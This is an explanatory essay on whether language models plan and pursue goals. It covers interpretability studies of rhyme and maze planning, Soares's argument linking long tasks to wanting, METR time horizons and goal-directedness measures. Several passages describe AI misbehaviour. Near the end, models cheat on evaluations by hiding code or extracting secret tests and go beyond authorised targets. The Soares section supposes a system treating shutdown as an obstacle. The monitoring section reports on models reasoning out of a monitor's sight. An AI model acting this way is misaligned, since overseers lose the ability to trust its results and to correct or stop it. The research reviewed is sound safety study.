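Researchers at Anthropic initially guessed that their model Claude wrote verse word by word without much forethought. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They used a tool that breaks the model's activations down into features, each associated with a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of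 the second line. Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and added one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

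Jacopin tried similar interventions on four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, and found no plan at the line break. Steering affected the rhyme only at the last position before the rhyming word, where a model that improvises would choose that word. At the line break, the added word usually became the first word of the new line and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin's tools mainly detected features that directly produce a word, so they could have missed a plan stored in another form. A final test avoided this problem by replacing the model's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

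These small models therefore probably improvise, or at least don't store a plan for the rhyme at the line break. Jacopin also cites Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who found rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that planning emerges with scale. Two of Jacopin's four models are from the same family. If planning does emerge with scale, failing to find it in a small model is poor evidence about larger ones. However, all of these experiments concern plans a few words long, which are far simpler than a plan for a research programme.

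Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for longer plans. They probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes one step at a time towards a goal square. One probe reconstructed the model's internal map of the maze. It identified roughly 70% of squares correctly and placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map. Some moves would be correct on that map by chance, so the figure slightly overstates how many errors the map explains.

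A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe correctly predicted the first move 41.5% of the time and all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% and 0.1%. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but accuracy on sequences of five or more moves fell. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the broader route towards representing the immediate move.

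A probe that had merely learned common routes would beat random guessing on this test, because routes through a maze often continue in the same direction. The interventions were also inconclusive. Patching a single layer at the positions the probes had read did not change the model's behaviour. Patching worked only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the description of the maze or immediately before the move. The study shows that the model contains information about upcoming moves, but not that it uses this information as a plan.

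Some researchers doubt that language models plan in any deep sense. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews tests in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models do well on examples like those in their training data and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Lappin attributes this to powerful pattern recognition and draws a similar conclusion about planning. That is a reasonable reading of the failures, but learned patterns can include a procedure for planning. The Sokoban network learned one, and it still formed plans when levels had extra boxes or when walls appeared partway through. Of these experiments, only the rhyme experiment shows a language model acting on a plan, and it covers a single line of verse.

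### Planning without visible reasoning

Developers often use one model to check another's written reasoning for signs of trouble. For example, an agent that decides it needs a second supplier of reagents may write down that sub-goal before it places an order. This monitoring works only if the model does the relevant thinking in writing.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. One test measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's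 GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after pre-training also reason better without written steps, as do models with certain design changes. Developers are always trying to improve prediction, so they are likely to improve this ability whether or not they intend to.

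Solving a 40-minute problem without writing out any reasoning doesn't prove that a model set itself sub-goals, since it may have recognised a type of problem it had already learned to solve in training. Either way, monitoring the model is difficult because it may be able to form short plans without writing anything down. Sub-goals that appear in written reasoning are useful evidence, but a monitor can now infer little about short plans from their absence.

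Long plans are harder to hide because an agent that works for days usually keeps notes and passes text between steps, which a monitor can read. AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but, as 凤凰网科技 reports, they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests covered only models told to do this, so they don't measure how often models omit things unprompted. Probes could in principle find sub-goals that a model doesn't write down, but researchers have to know what to look for, and in the maze study the best probe recovered a five-move plan less than a tenth of the time.

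## The argument that solving long tasks amounts to wanting things

A network that plans a rhyme or a route for a box doesn't obviously want anything. In 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that planning and wanting are much harder to separate on long-horizon tasks, which have many steps that depend on earlier ones and obstacles that nobody can fully foresee. Language models at the time were bad at such tasks and showed little sign of having desires. Some people took the apparent lack of desires as evidence against earlier warnings about goal-seeking machines. Soares replied that both observations had the same explanation, and that as AI systems got better at long tasks, they would start to behave as if they wanted things.

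### Soares's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A system working on a long-horizon task will meet obstacles that it did not foresee.
2. To succeed reliably, it has to get round each obstacle and then turn back towards the same outcome. If it took up a new target each time, it would seldom reach the original one.
3. Reliably reaching one outcome, from many starting points and despite many obstacles, is wanting in the behaviourist sense.
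4. A system that becomes good at long-horizon tasks therefore also comes to want things in this sense.

Persistence matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose that curing a disease involves 50 serious obstacles, and failing at any one ends the project. If a system overcomes each obstacle 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds a cure in about one attempt in 200. At 99% per obstacle, it succeeds about 60% of the time. It needs 99.8% per obstacle to succeed in nine attempts out of ten.

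Soares illustrates this sense of wanting with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it threw out the oranges somebody had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

Given this definition, the conclusion is close to a tautology, as Soares acknowledges. A system that reliably completes long tasks despite obstacles reliably brings about outcomes despite obstacles. This makes the conclusion hard to deny, but it also limits what follows from it. An agent that keeps working until it finds a cure wants a cure in this sense, but that is what the institute asked it to find.

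Soares also makes a more worrying claim, for which he says he offers even less argument. He thinks the outcome a system pursues need not be the one its developers trained it to achieve or asked for. Evolution selected early humans for leaving many descendants, and this produced desires for things like good food and the admiration of friends. Until humans invented birth control, an observer might have concluded that they wanted to spread their genes. Soares expects a trained system to pursue a similar mix of things that happened to accompany success in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle to get round.

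One commenter doubted that a careful observer would have been fooled for long, since an Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1850 BC contains contraceptive recipes. This is some reason to hope that people could notice early on that a system's aims don't match its training, but only if the system acts on those aims where people can see it.

### Why a system cannot plan everything in advance

The system could instead write out a complete plan and halt, leaving people to follow it. Soares answers that for hard problems the complete plan is too big to write. For example, a research programme might consist of 20 biology experiments with five possible results each, where the best choice of experiment depends on all the earlier results. The plan needs one instruction for the first experiment, five for the second, 25 for the third, and so on, for a total of (5^20 − 1)/4, or about 24 trillion. The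 researchers would use only 20 of them. A system that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment makes only those 20 choices.

Writing a complete plan is even harder than the count implies. A surprising result may force researchers to rethink how the disease works, and whoever wrote the plan would have to do that rethinking in advance for every result that might occur. Soares therefore regards a reasoner as a compressed plan. It contains general instructions for making sense of results and applies them only to the results that actually occur. Similarly, a chess program has to keep running during a game because no list of moves written at the start could cover all the opponent's replies.

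Some long tasks have short plans. A thermostat can respond to an endless series of temperatures with two fixed rules, and laboratory staff can handle many failures by following a written instruction to repeat the test with fresh reagents. A plan written in advance fails when the right response depends on understanding what has just happened, which is probably common in research on a disease that has no treatment.

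The institute could instead report each result to the system and ask only for the next step. This solves the problem of size, but the system now reasons about each result as it comes in, so the people and the system together steer towards a cure. Critics reply that the system itself still need not care about the cure. In their example, developers train an agent for six-month projects by having a person rate how promising each hour of its work looks. Such an agent might aim only at a good rating for the next hour.

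It is uncertain how well that agent would perform. A rater could easily undervalue a step that only becomes useful months later, such as building an instrument that reveals nothing by itself. But training an agent on the final results of six-month projects would be slow and expensive. Employees who mostly want to satisfy their managers can together finish projects that take years, which gives the critics some support. However, someone higher up in the company usually does want the project to succeed, so the example shows only that the employees doing the work don't all need to want that themselves.

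### Thermostats, wasps and drivers

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in chapter 3 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Road to Wanting*, in the book's supplement, starts with a thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the cooling above 74°F. It keeps a house within that range in very different weather, which is a little like wanting. But it cannot predict, compare options or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it keeps running the heating.

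Yudkowsky and Soares then discuss the golden digger wasp, citing a famous report by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight inside after two or three repetitions. A version of the story popular among computer scientists omits this second wasp. Yudkowsky and Soares include her because she behaved as if she had learned that her routine was failing, though they allow that she may only have had slightly more flexible reflexes.

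Yudkowsky and Soares speculate that a beaver may treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by whatever means work. If the first twigs it fetches are rotten and snap, it can look for a different kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the advantage of flexible planning by comparing a driver who memorises turns with one who learns the street map. To travel between any two of 100 destinations, the first driver would need to memorise 9,900 routes. The second can work out any of these trips from the map, and find a detour if a road is closed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution favoured small steps from memorised routines towards predicting and planning long before any animal was as intelligent as a human, because otherwise mice would not have kept brains that are so much larger than those of spiders and use so much more energy.

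This is a good argument that planning helps even in small amounts, and the Sokoban network that learned to plan from reward alone fits it well. But the comparison of drivers also supports the other side, because a street map does not contain a destination, and a driver who knows it can take any passenger anywhere.

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also from the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to medicine. They think a system without much persistence might cure Alzheimer's disease if the cure turns out to be a simple drug. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a system that understands biology far better than today's scientists do, and that curing ageing seems to require one persistent and strategic enough to work out what it needs to learn and then learn it.

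Yudkowsky and Soares cite a security test of OpenAI's model o1 as an early sign of such drive. The model's task was to obtain a secret from a server, but the server had failed to start. o1 found a gap in the testing setup, launched a new copy of the server and made it print the secret. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems in general, not to hack. The episode is good evidence of persistence, but it is no evidence that o1 had a goal of its own, because the testers had told it to find the secret.

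### Whether a new prompt changes what the system wants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that Soares's argument relies on two meanings of "want". If a user asks a language model how to achieve something, it proposes methods that take account of the obstacles, and it will often succeed if developers connect it to tools. This counts as wanting by Soares's definition. But the user can change what the system wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people cannot control or test for. Christiano accused Soares of defending the claim that a system pursues the task it has, then drawing conclusions, such as that it will undermine safety measures, that would follow only if it had wants of this second kind.

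This objection suggests a simple test. Suppose a system gives excellent advice on lowering a blood marker. If it gives equally good advice on raising the marker when asked, it has a general skill at predicting consequences, and the apparent desire to lower the marker came from the question. Christiano does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many different situations may come to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it, but he does not think this has much to do with the length of the tasks.

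The best reply, which a defender of Soares made in the same exchange, is that a want people can control is still a want. Soares said that skill at long tasks goes with wanting, and whether people can see and change what the system wants is a separate question. This reply preserves his four steps but makes their conclusion much weaker. They would show that a superintelligence told to cure a disease will pursue a cure stubbornly, but not whether it will pursue anything else.

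How controllable an agent's wants remain depends partly on where its persistence comes from. In 2023, critics could point out that people wrote the prompts and scaffolding that made language models act as agents, and that anyone could read an agent's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. One critic accepted that these facts would be less reassuring if the persistence came mostly from reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the If Anyone Builds It supplement, points out that developers now train models to complete tasks as well as to predict text. Written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide to what a model is working out, according to the AI Security Institute's tests.

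Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers can control a model's temperament precisely. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the If Anyone Builds It supplement, they recall that xAI told its model Grok not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims, and Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler". This shows that an instruction can have unintended effects, but to refute Christiano they would need a system that keeps pursuing its old goal after people have told it to pursue another.

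Their point about incentives is stronger. When AI systems acted lazily, companies retrained them to be more persistent, and harder tasks will give companies more reason to do so. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* similarly argues that systems which only advise people will be less useful than those that act. Commercial pressure makes persistent systems likely even if solving hard problems does not require them.

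### Chess programs and temporary goals

A chess program plans many moves ahead but doesn't respond to anything outside the game. If its opponent knocks over the table or refuses to move the program's pieces, the program does nothing. One critic presented this as a dilemma. If the program wants to win, then we can't infer much about how a system will behave in the real world from the fact that it wants something. If the program doesn't want to win, then a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

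Soares would say that the chess program does want something, in a narrow way, because it steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays. It is harmless because its model of the world contains only the pieces and the rules. A system that runs a medical research programme needs a model that includes suppliers, regulators and the staff who can switch it off, so it can recognise many more things as obstacles. This answer works well for tasks like medical research, but less well for proving a theorem, which can take just as much planning but where nearly all the obstacles are mathematical. A very capable theorem prover could, like a chess program, plan without taking its surroundings into account.

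Being able to pursue a goal is also different from having one. A person can spend a year planning a wedding without making it the purpose of their life. Similarly, an AI assistant might search hard for a good plan whenever somebody gives it a task, and stop when the task is done. In programming terms, optimisation would be a subroutine that the system runs when needed, while something else decides what to do next.

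Defenders of Soares reply that something must give the subroutine its goals. They argue that people who answer a hard question usually do so for the sake of something else, such as money or friendship, and that a system able to answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too. This reply relies heavily on the comparison with people, but in an AI agent, the part that starts the search could be a few lines of ordinary software that wait for a request.

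Even human goals are often temporary. One participant in the debate compared them to a business that someone starts when apple pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, with no resistance from the business itself. Another answered that the owner probably wants money or status, and that these desires last. It remains unclear whether an AI agent has anything like these lasting desires behind its temporary goals. A temporary goal can still matter a great deal. If an agent works on one task for six months with little supervision, its goal determines what it does during that time, whether or not it keeps the goal afterwards.

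### Whether a machine can want anything

Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, rejects the idea more generally in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity. He thinks of computing as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions for reading input, using memory and producing output. Such a device can be extremely hard to understand. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell from a program's code whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Fortnow warns against mistaking this complexity for desire. In his view, goal-oriented behaviour is a property of an AI system's training, not evidence of independent agency. He is more worried about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

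Readers of the blog replied that if human brains also work by computation, a system can follow instructions at a low level and still have desires at a higher one. One reader mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in a similar sense in *Learning to Want*, from the If Anyone Builds It supplement. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, followed instructions and also steered the board towards winning positions, though it was its engineers who wished to become famous by beating him.

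Fortnow is right, though, that people can talk about what a system wants instead of explaining how it works. He complains that the book introduces an AI system's wants as a way of reasoning about it, but later treats the system as acting in its own interest. An observer can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some quantity if they choose the quantity afterwards. Saying that a system wants an outcome is informative only if the observer names the outcome in advance and the system still reaches it when it meets new obstacles. Fabre's first wasp, for example, looked purposeful only until he moved her cricket. Similarly, a system's persistence through many laboratory failures is a reason to expect it to persist through the next one. It is much weaker evidence about what the system would do if people tried to switch it off, because that depends on what produces the persistence.

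### A dated prediction about novels

Soares gave long book series with plenty of foreshadowing as an example of a task that AI was bad at. One critic thought AI could write such books without becoming goal-directed in general. The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that win at least half of blind comparisons with a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges could be people, or language models that agree with people at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. The critic was 85% confident that, if this came true, AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, so the chance of both was roughly 60%.

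A year after the deadline, nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Before the deadline, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with writers trained in creative writing degree programs. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. According to the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), writing experts judged the human work better when the models had only simple instructions, though many ordinary readers preferred the AI's. When the researchers trained a model on an author's books, even experts often preferred its writing.

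Readers also have trouble recognising AI-written short stories. In a study that Il Foglio described in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), about 900 people tried to tell human texts from AI ones. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in another, no better than chance. The study also found that the AI texts often suited readers' tastes better. But these were short texts, and a novel has to stay coherent for hundreds of pages.

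AI judges had already reached the required level of agreement for short stories. *LitBench* (2025) tested them on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. The best off-the-shelf model agreed with people 73% of the time, and models trained for the task reached 78%. These results don't show that AI judges would agree with people as often about novels.

People find whole books hard to judge. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), human raters scored AI-written books that averaged 49,000 words. Their agreement was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The raters in *MultiGhostBench* (2026) read only five passages from each book. *AutoFiction*, a platform with 41 AI-generated books, collects readers' reviews and comments and measures how long they read. These projects may show where AI-written books succeed or fail, but rating such books is different from comparing them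 blind with novels from a bookstore. The prediction therefore remains unsettled for novels, though it has some support from short pieces.

Even a clear result would not have decided much about wanting, because the critic had no agreed definition of "tool-like", and another participant thought that defining it was almost the whole disagreement. A novel is also a poor test of Soares's argument because even a long one need not hold many surprises for its author. As Christiano pointed out, a writer can decide what will happen and then add the foreshadowing. A six-month laboratory project would be a better test, since an agent cannot decide in advance how the experiments will turn out.

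## Whether more capable models pursue goals more consistently

AI models can now complete much longer tasks than they could when Soares linked success at such tasks to wanting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If Soares is right, these models should also be pursuing goals more consistently.

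### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

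METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is a typical long task, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This is close to what Soares meant by a long-horizon task.

A longer horizon is good evidence that a model is more capable, but much weaker evidence that it is more persistent. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of human work, raising its horizon from one hour to 27 would mean getting through each hour 97.5% of the time instead of 50%. Real failures are less evenly spread. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed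 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that lost its way from time to time would probably fail occasionally on nearly all of them. GPT-5's results depended mostly on the task, which suggests that it either had the necessary skills or lacked them. METR also notes that agents can often write in one go code that people would write by trial and error, so a task that takes a person many attempts may have few obstacles for a model.

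The lengths are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

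Models also do worse on work that is harder to check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. It also reports a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly five and eleven hours, which are 33 and 41 times higher.

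### Separating willingness from ability

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second cause separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

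goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (potential result − random result)

The potential result is what the model would achieve if it fully used its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the model achieves this result, and a score of 0 means it does no better than acting at random.

The potential result is difficult to estimate. In one task, a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can from a set of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to 0.2 cm.

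Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate the height of one block as a separate subtask and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size on every block and picks the two that seem tallest. With five blocks, random pairs average 15 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17.4 cm and the model averages 16.2 cm, the model beats random by 1.2 cm and the builder beats it by 2.4 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/2.4, or 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measurements allow.

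In a second task, the model is given the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. The subtasks are to generate possible arrangements, calculate the height of the towers in each, and pick the best one. A third task adds building the towers. One time in five, a random action replaces the one the model chose, and one time in five, an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears in the status report. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

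Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1, the score for a fully goal-directed model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring, though the small gap may have been due to chance. When models fell short, it was usually because they took too few measurements. Most estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one part of building a tower. Prompts that urged the models to try hard helped only somewhat.

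A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and agreed with more direct tests of persistence. In one test, a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through, and the model can start again or give up. Another counts the measurements a model takes before settling on an estimate, although a model stuck repeating itself would also look persistent.

The two highest-scoring models were among the newest, as one would expect if goal-directedness rises with capability. But eight models are too few to establish a trend, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses. Low scores may also reflect inability rather than unwillingness, since a model could do well on every subtask and still be unable to keep five uncertain heights in mind while planning a tower. Everitt and colleagues report that low goal-directedness differs from the general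 decline in performance that comes with longer inputs, which makes inability a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Mazes, keys and the observer's choice of goal

Arghal and colleagues, who probed GPT-OSS-20B for plans, also tested how consistently it moved towards a goal square. They used grids from 7 to 15 squares wide, ranging from no obstacles to a full maze, and counted how often the model chose an optimal move. It did so less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which is some evidence that the model was responding to the goal rather than to familiar-looking layouts.

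The model also handled a necessary sub-goal well, fetching the key and reaching the goal in all 100 runs when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another set of mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in the same mazes without a key. The model seems to have learned that keys are worth having, and it sometimes acted on this when a key didn't help it reach the goal.

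Whether the detour counts as a failure of goal-directedness depends on which goal the observer has in mind. Picking up a useless key is a mistake if the goal is only to reach the square, but a good move if the goal is to collect the key and then reach the square. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a similar objection, that goal-directedness depends partly on how the observer describes the behaviour. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the objection, behavioural measures work less well when a goal is coarse or underspecified, and when there is uncertainty or more than one agent.

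Observers can narrow the choice of goals by checking how well each one predicts new behaviour, an approach that MacDermott and colleagues developed in 2024. Someone who says that the model wants the key must explain why it left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door. Prediction may not be enough to identify the goal, however, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. A model that walks into a wall may be pursuing the goal but be mistaken about the layout, as many of GPT-OSS-20B's errors suggested. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a goal-directedness score that relies on a single assumed goal, but some goals still explain a model's behaviour better than others.

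### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Even a model that often fails might fail in a consistent direction, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. If a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias. If its answers are scattered over the options, much of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

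error-incoherence = variance / error

It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. On a question about being disconnected, which they chose as an example for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample.

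Models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so this doesn't mean that long reasoning causes incoherence. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

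The effect of model size on coherence depended on the difficulty of the questions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more coherent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent than smaller ones on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

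Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Each network then made 2,048 moves from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the average end point to the true minimum, and variance was how widely the end points were scattered. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, so the networks seemed to learn where the minimum was before they learned to reach it reliably. This result is relevant to the idea that training produces optimisers, but these networks learned only by imitation. Reinforcement learning, which could have rewarded them for reaching the minimum, might have produced a different result.

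Averaging several answers makes a model's errors more coherent. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, incoherence (variance's share of the total error) is 75%. Averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.03 and incoherence to about 23%. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't repeat an irreversible action. But it could check its work and correct mistakes as it goes, which Hägele and colleagues expect would have a similar effect.

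They conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### The case of a single pass/fail test

Working out the measure for one test shows how much it can reveal about goals. Suppose a model passes a test with probability q. Its score is 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, and the target is 1. Then:

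- error = 1 − q
- bias² = (1 − q)²
- variance = q(1 − q)
- error-incoherence = q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q

On a single test that a model sometimes fails, error-incoherence is therefore just the model's success rate. If that rate improves from 20% to 90%, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Yet the model brings about the intended outcome far more reliably, which counts as wanting that outcome more in the behaviourist sense. Error-incoherence describes the failures that remain, so it can rise while a model pursues its assigned goal more consistently overall.

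Hägele and colleagues sum the variance over many tests and then divide by the total error, so the result also depends on how failures are distributed. If GPT-5 passed half the time on the third of METR's two-hour tasks where its results varied, its incoherence across all of those tasks would be 0.25/1.5, or about 17%. A model with a 50% chance of passing every task would have the same average success rate but an incoherence of 50%. GPT-5's errors were thus mostly consistent, but that doesn't mean it had a goal of failing those tasks. It probably couldn't do them. Bias in this sense includes inability as well as the pursuit of a wrong goal.

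This arithmetic could explain part of the effect of model size. On a hard question, a larger model may go from almost never succeeding to succeeding half the time, which raises incoherence. On easy questions, it may answer all but a few correctly and get those few wrong every time, which lowers incoherence. Both changes can happen without any difference in the models' goals. The explanation is only partial because the measure for multiple-choice questions also depends on how a model's wrong answers are spread over the options.

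The effect of longer action sequences is harder to explain this way. In the software tasks, attempts with more actions scored about as well as attempts with fewer, but their errors were more incoherent. Because the scores were similar, this means the failures were less predictable, spread over more of the tests instead of recurring on the same ones.

An agent with a stable goal can still fail unpredictably. Suppose an agent meant to cure a disease always tries to lower a certain blood marker, and half of the treatments that lower it also cure patients. If testers record only whether patients recover, the agent passes half the time and its incoherence is 0.5, although its goal never changed. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with known right answers and say that finding hidden goals remains a separate problem. They also worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias would cause most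 of the errors of more capable models. Their results are therefore evidence against the assumption that capable models always fail coherently, but they provide little evidence about which goals a model has.

### Working around restrictions

Recent models have also completed tasks in ways that people had forbidden. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

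This behaviour is persistent and resourceful, but it is unclear what goal it served. The model may have been trying to get a passing score by any means, or treated the restrictions as less important than the result the prompt asked for. METR thinks the prompts in the agent software can also affect how often models cheat. If so, some of the behaviour depends on the instructions, as we would expect if Christiano's objection to Soares is right.

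A model can become much better at difficult tasks without becoming more likely to overstep its limits to complete them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test itself, and GPT-6 Astra might still go beyond its authorised target in other situations.

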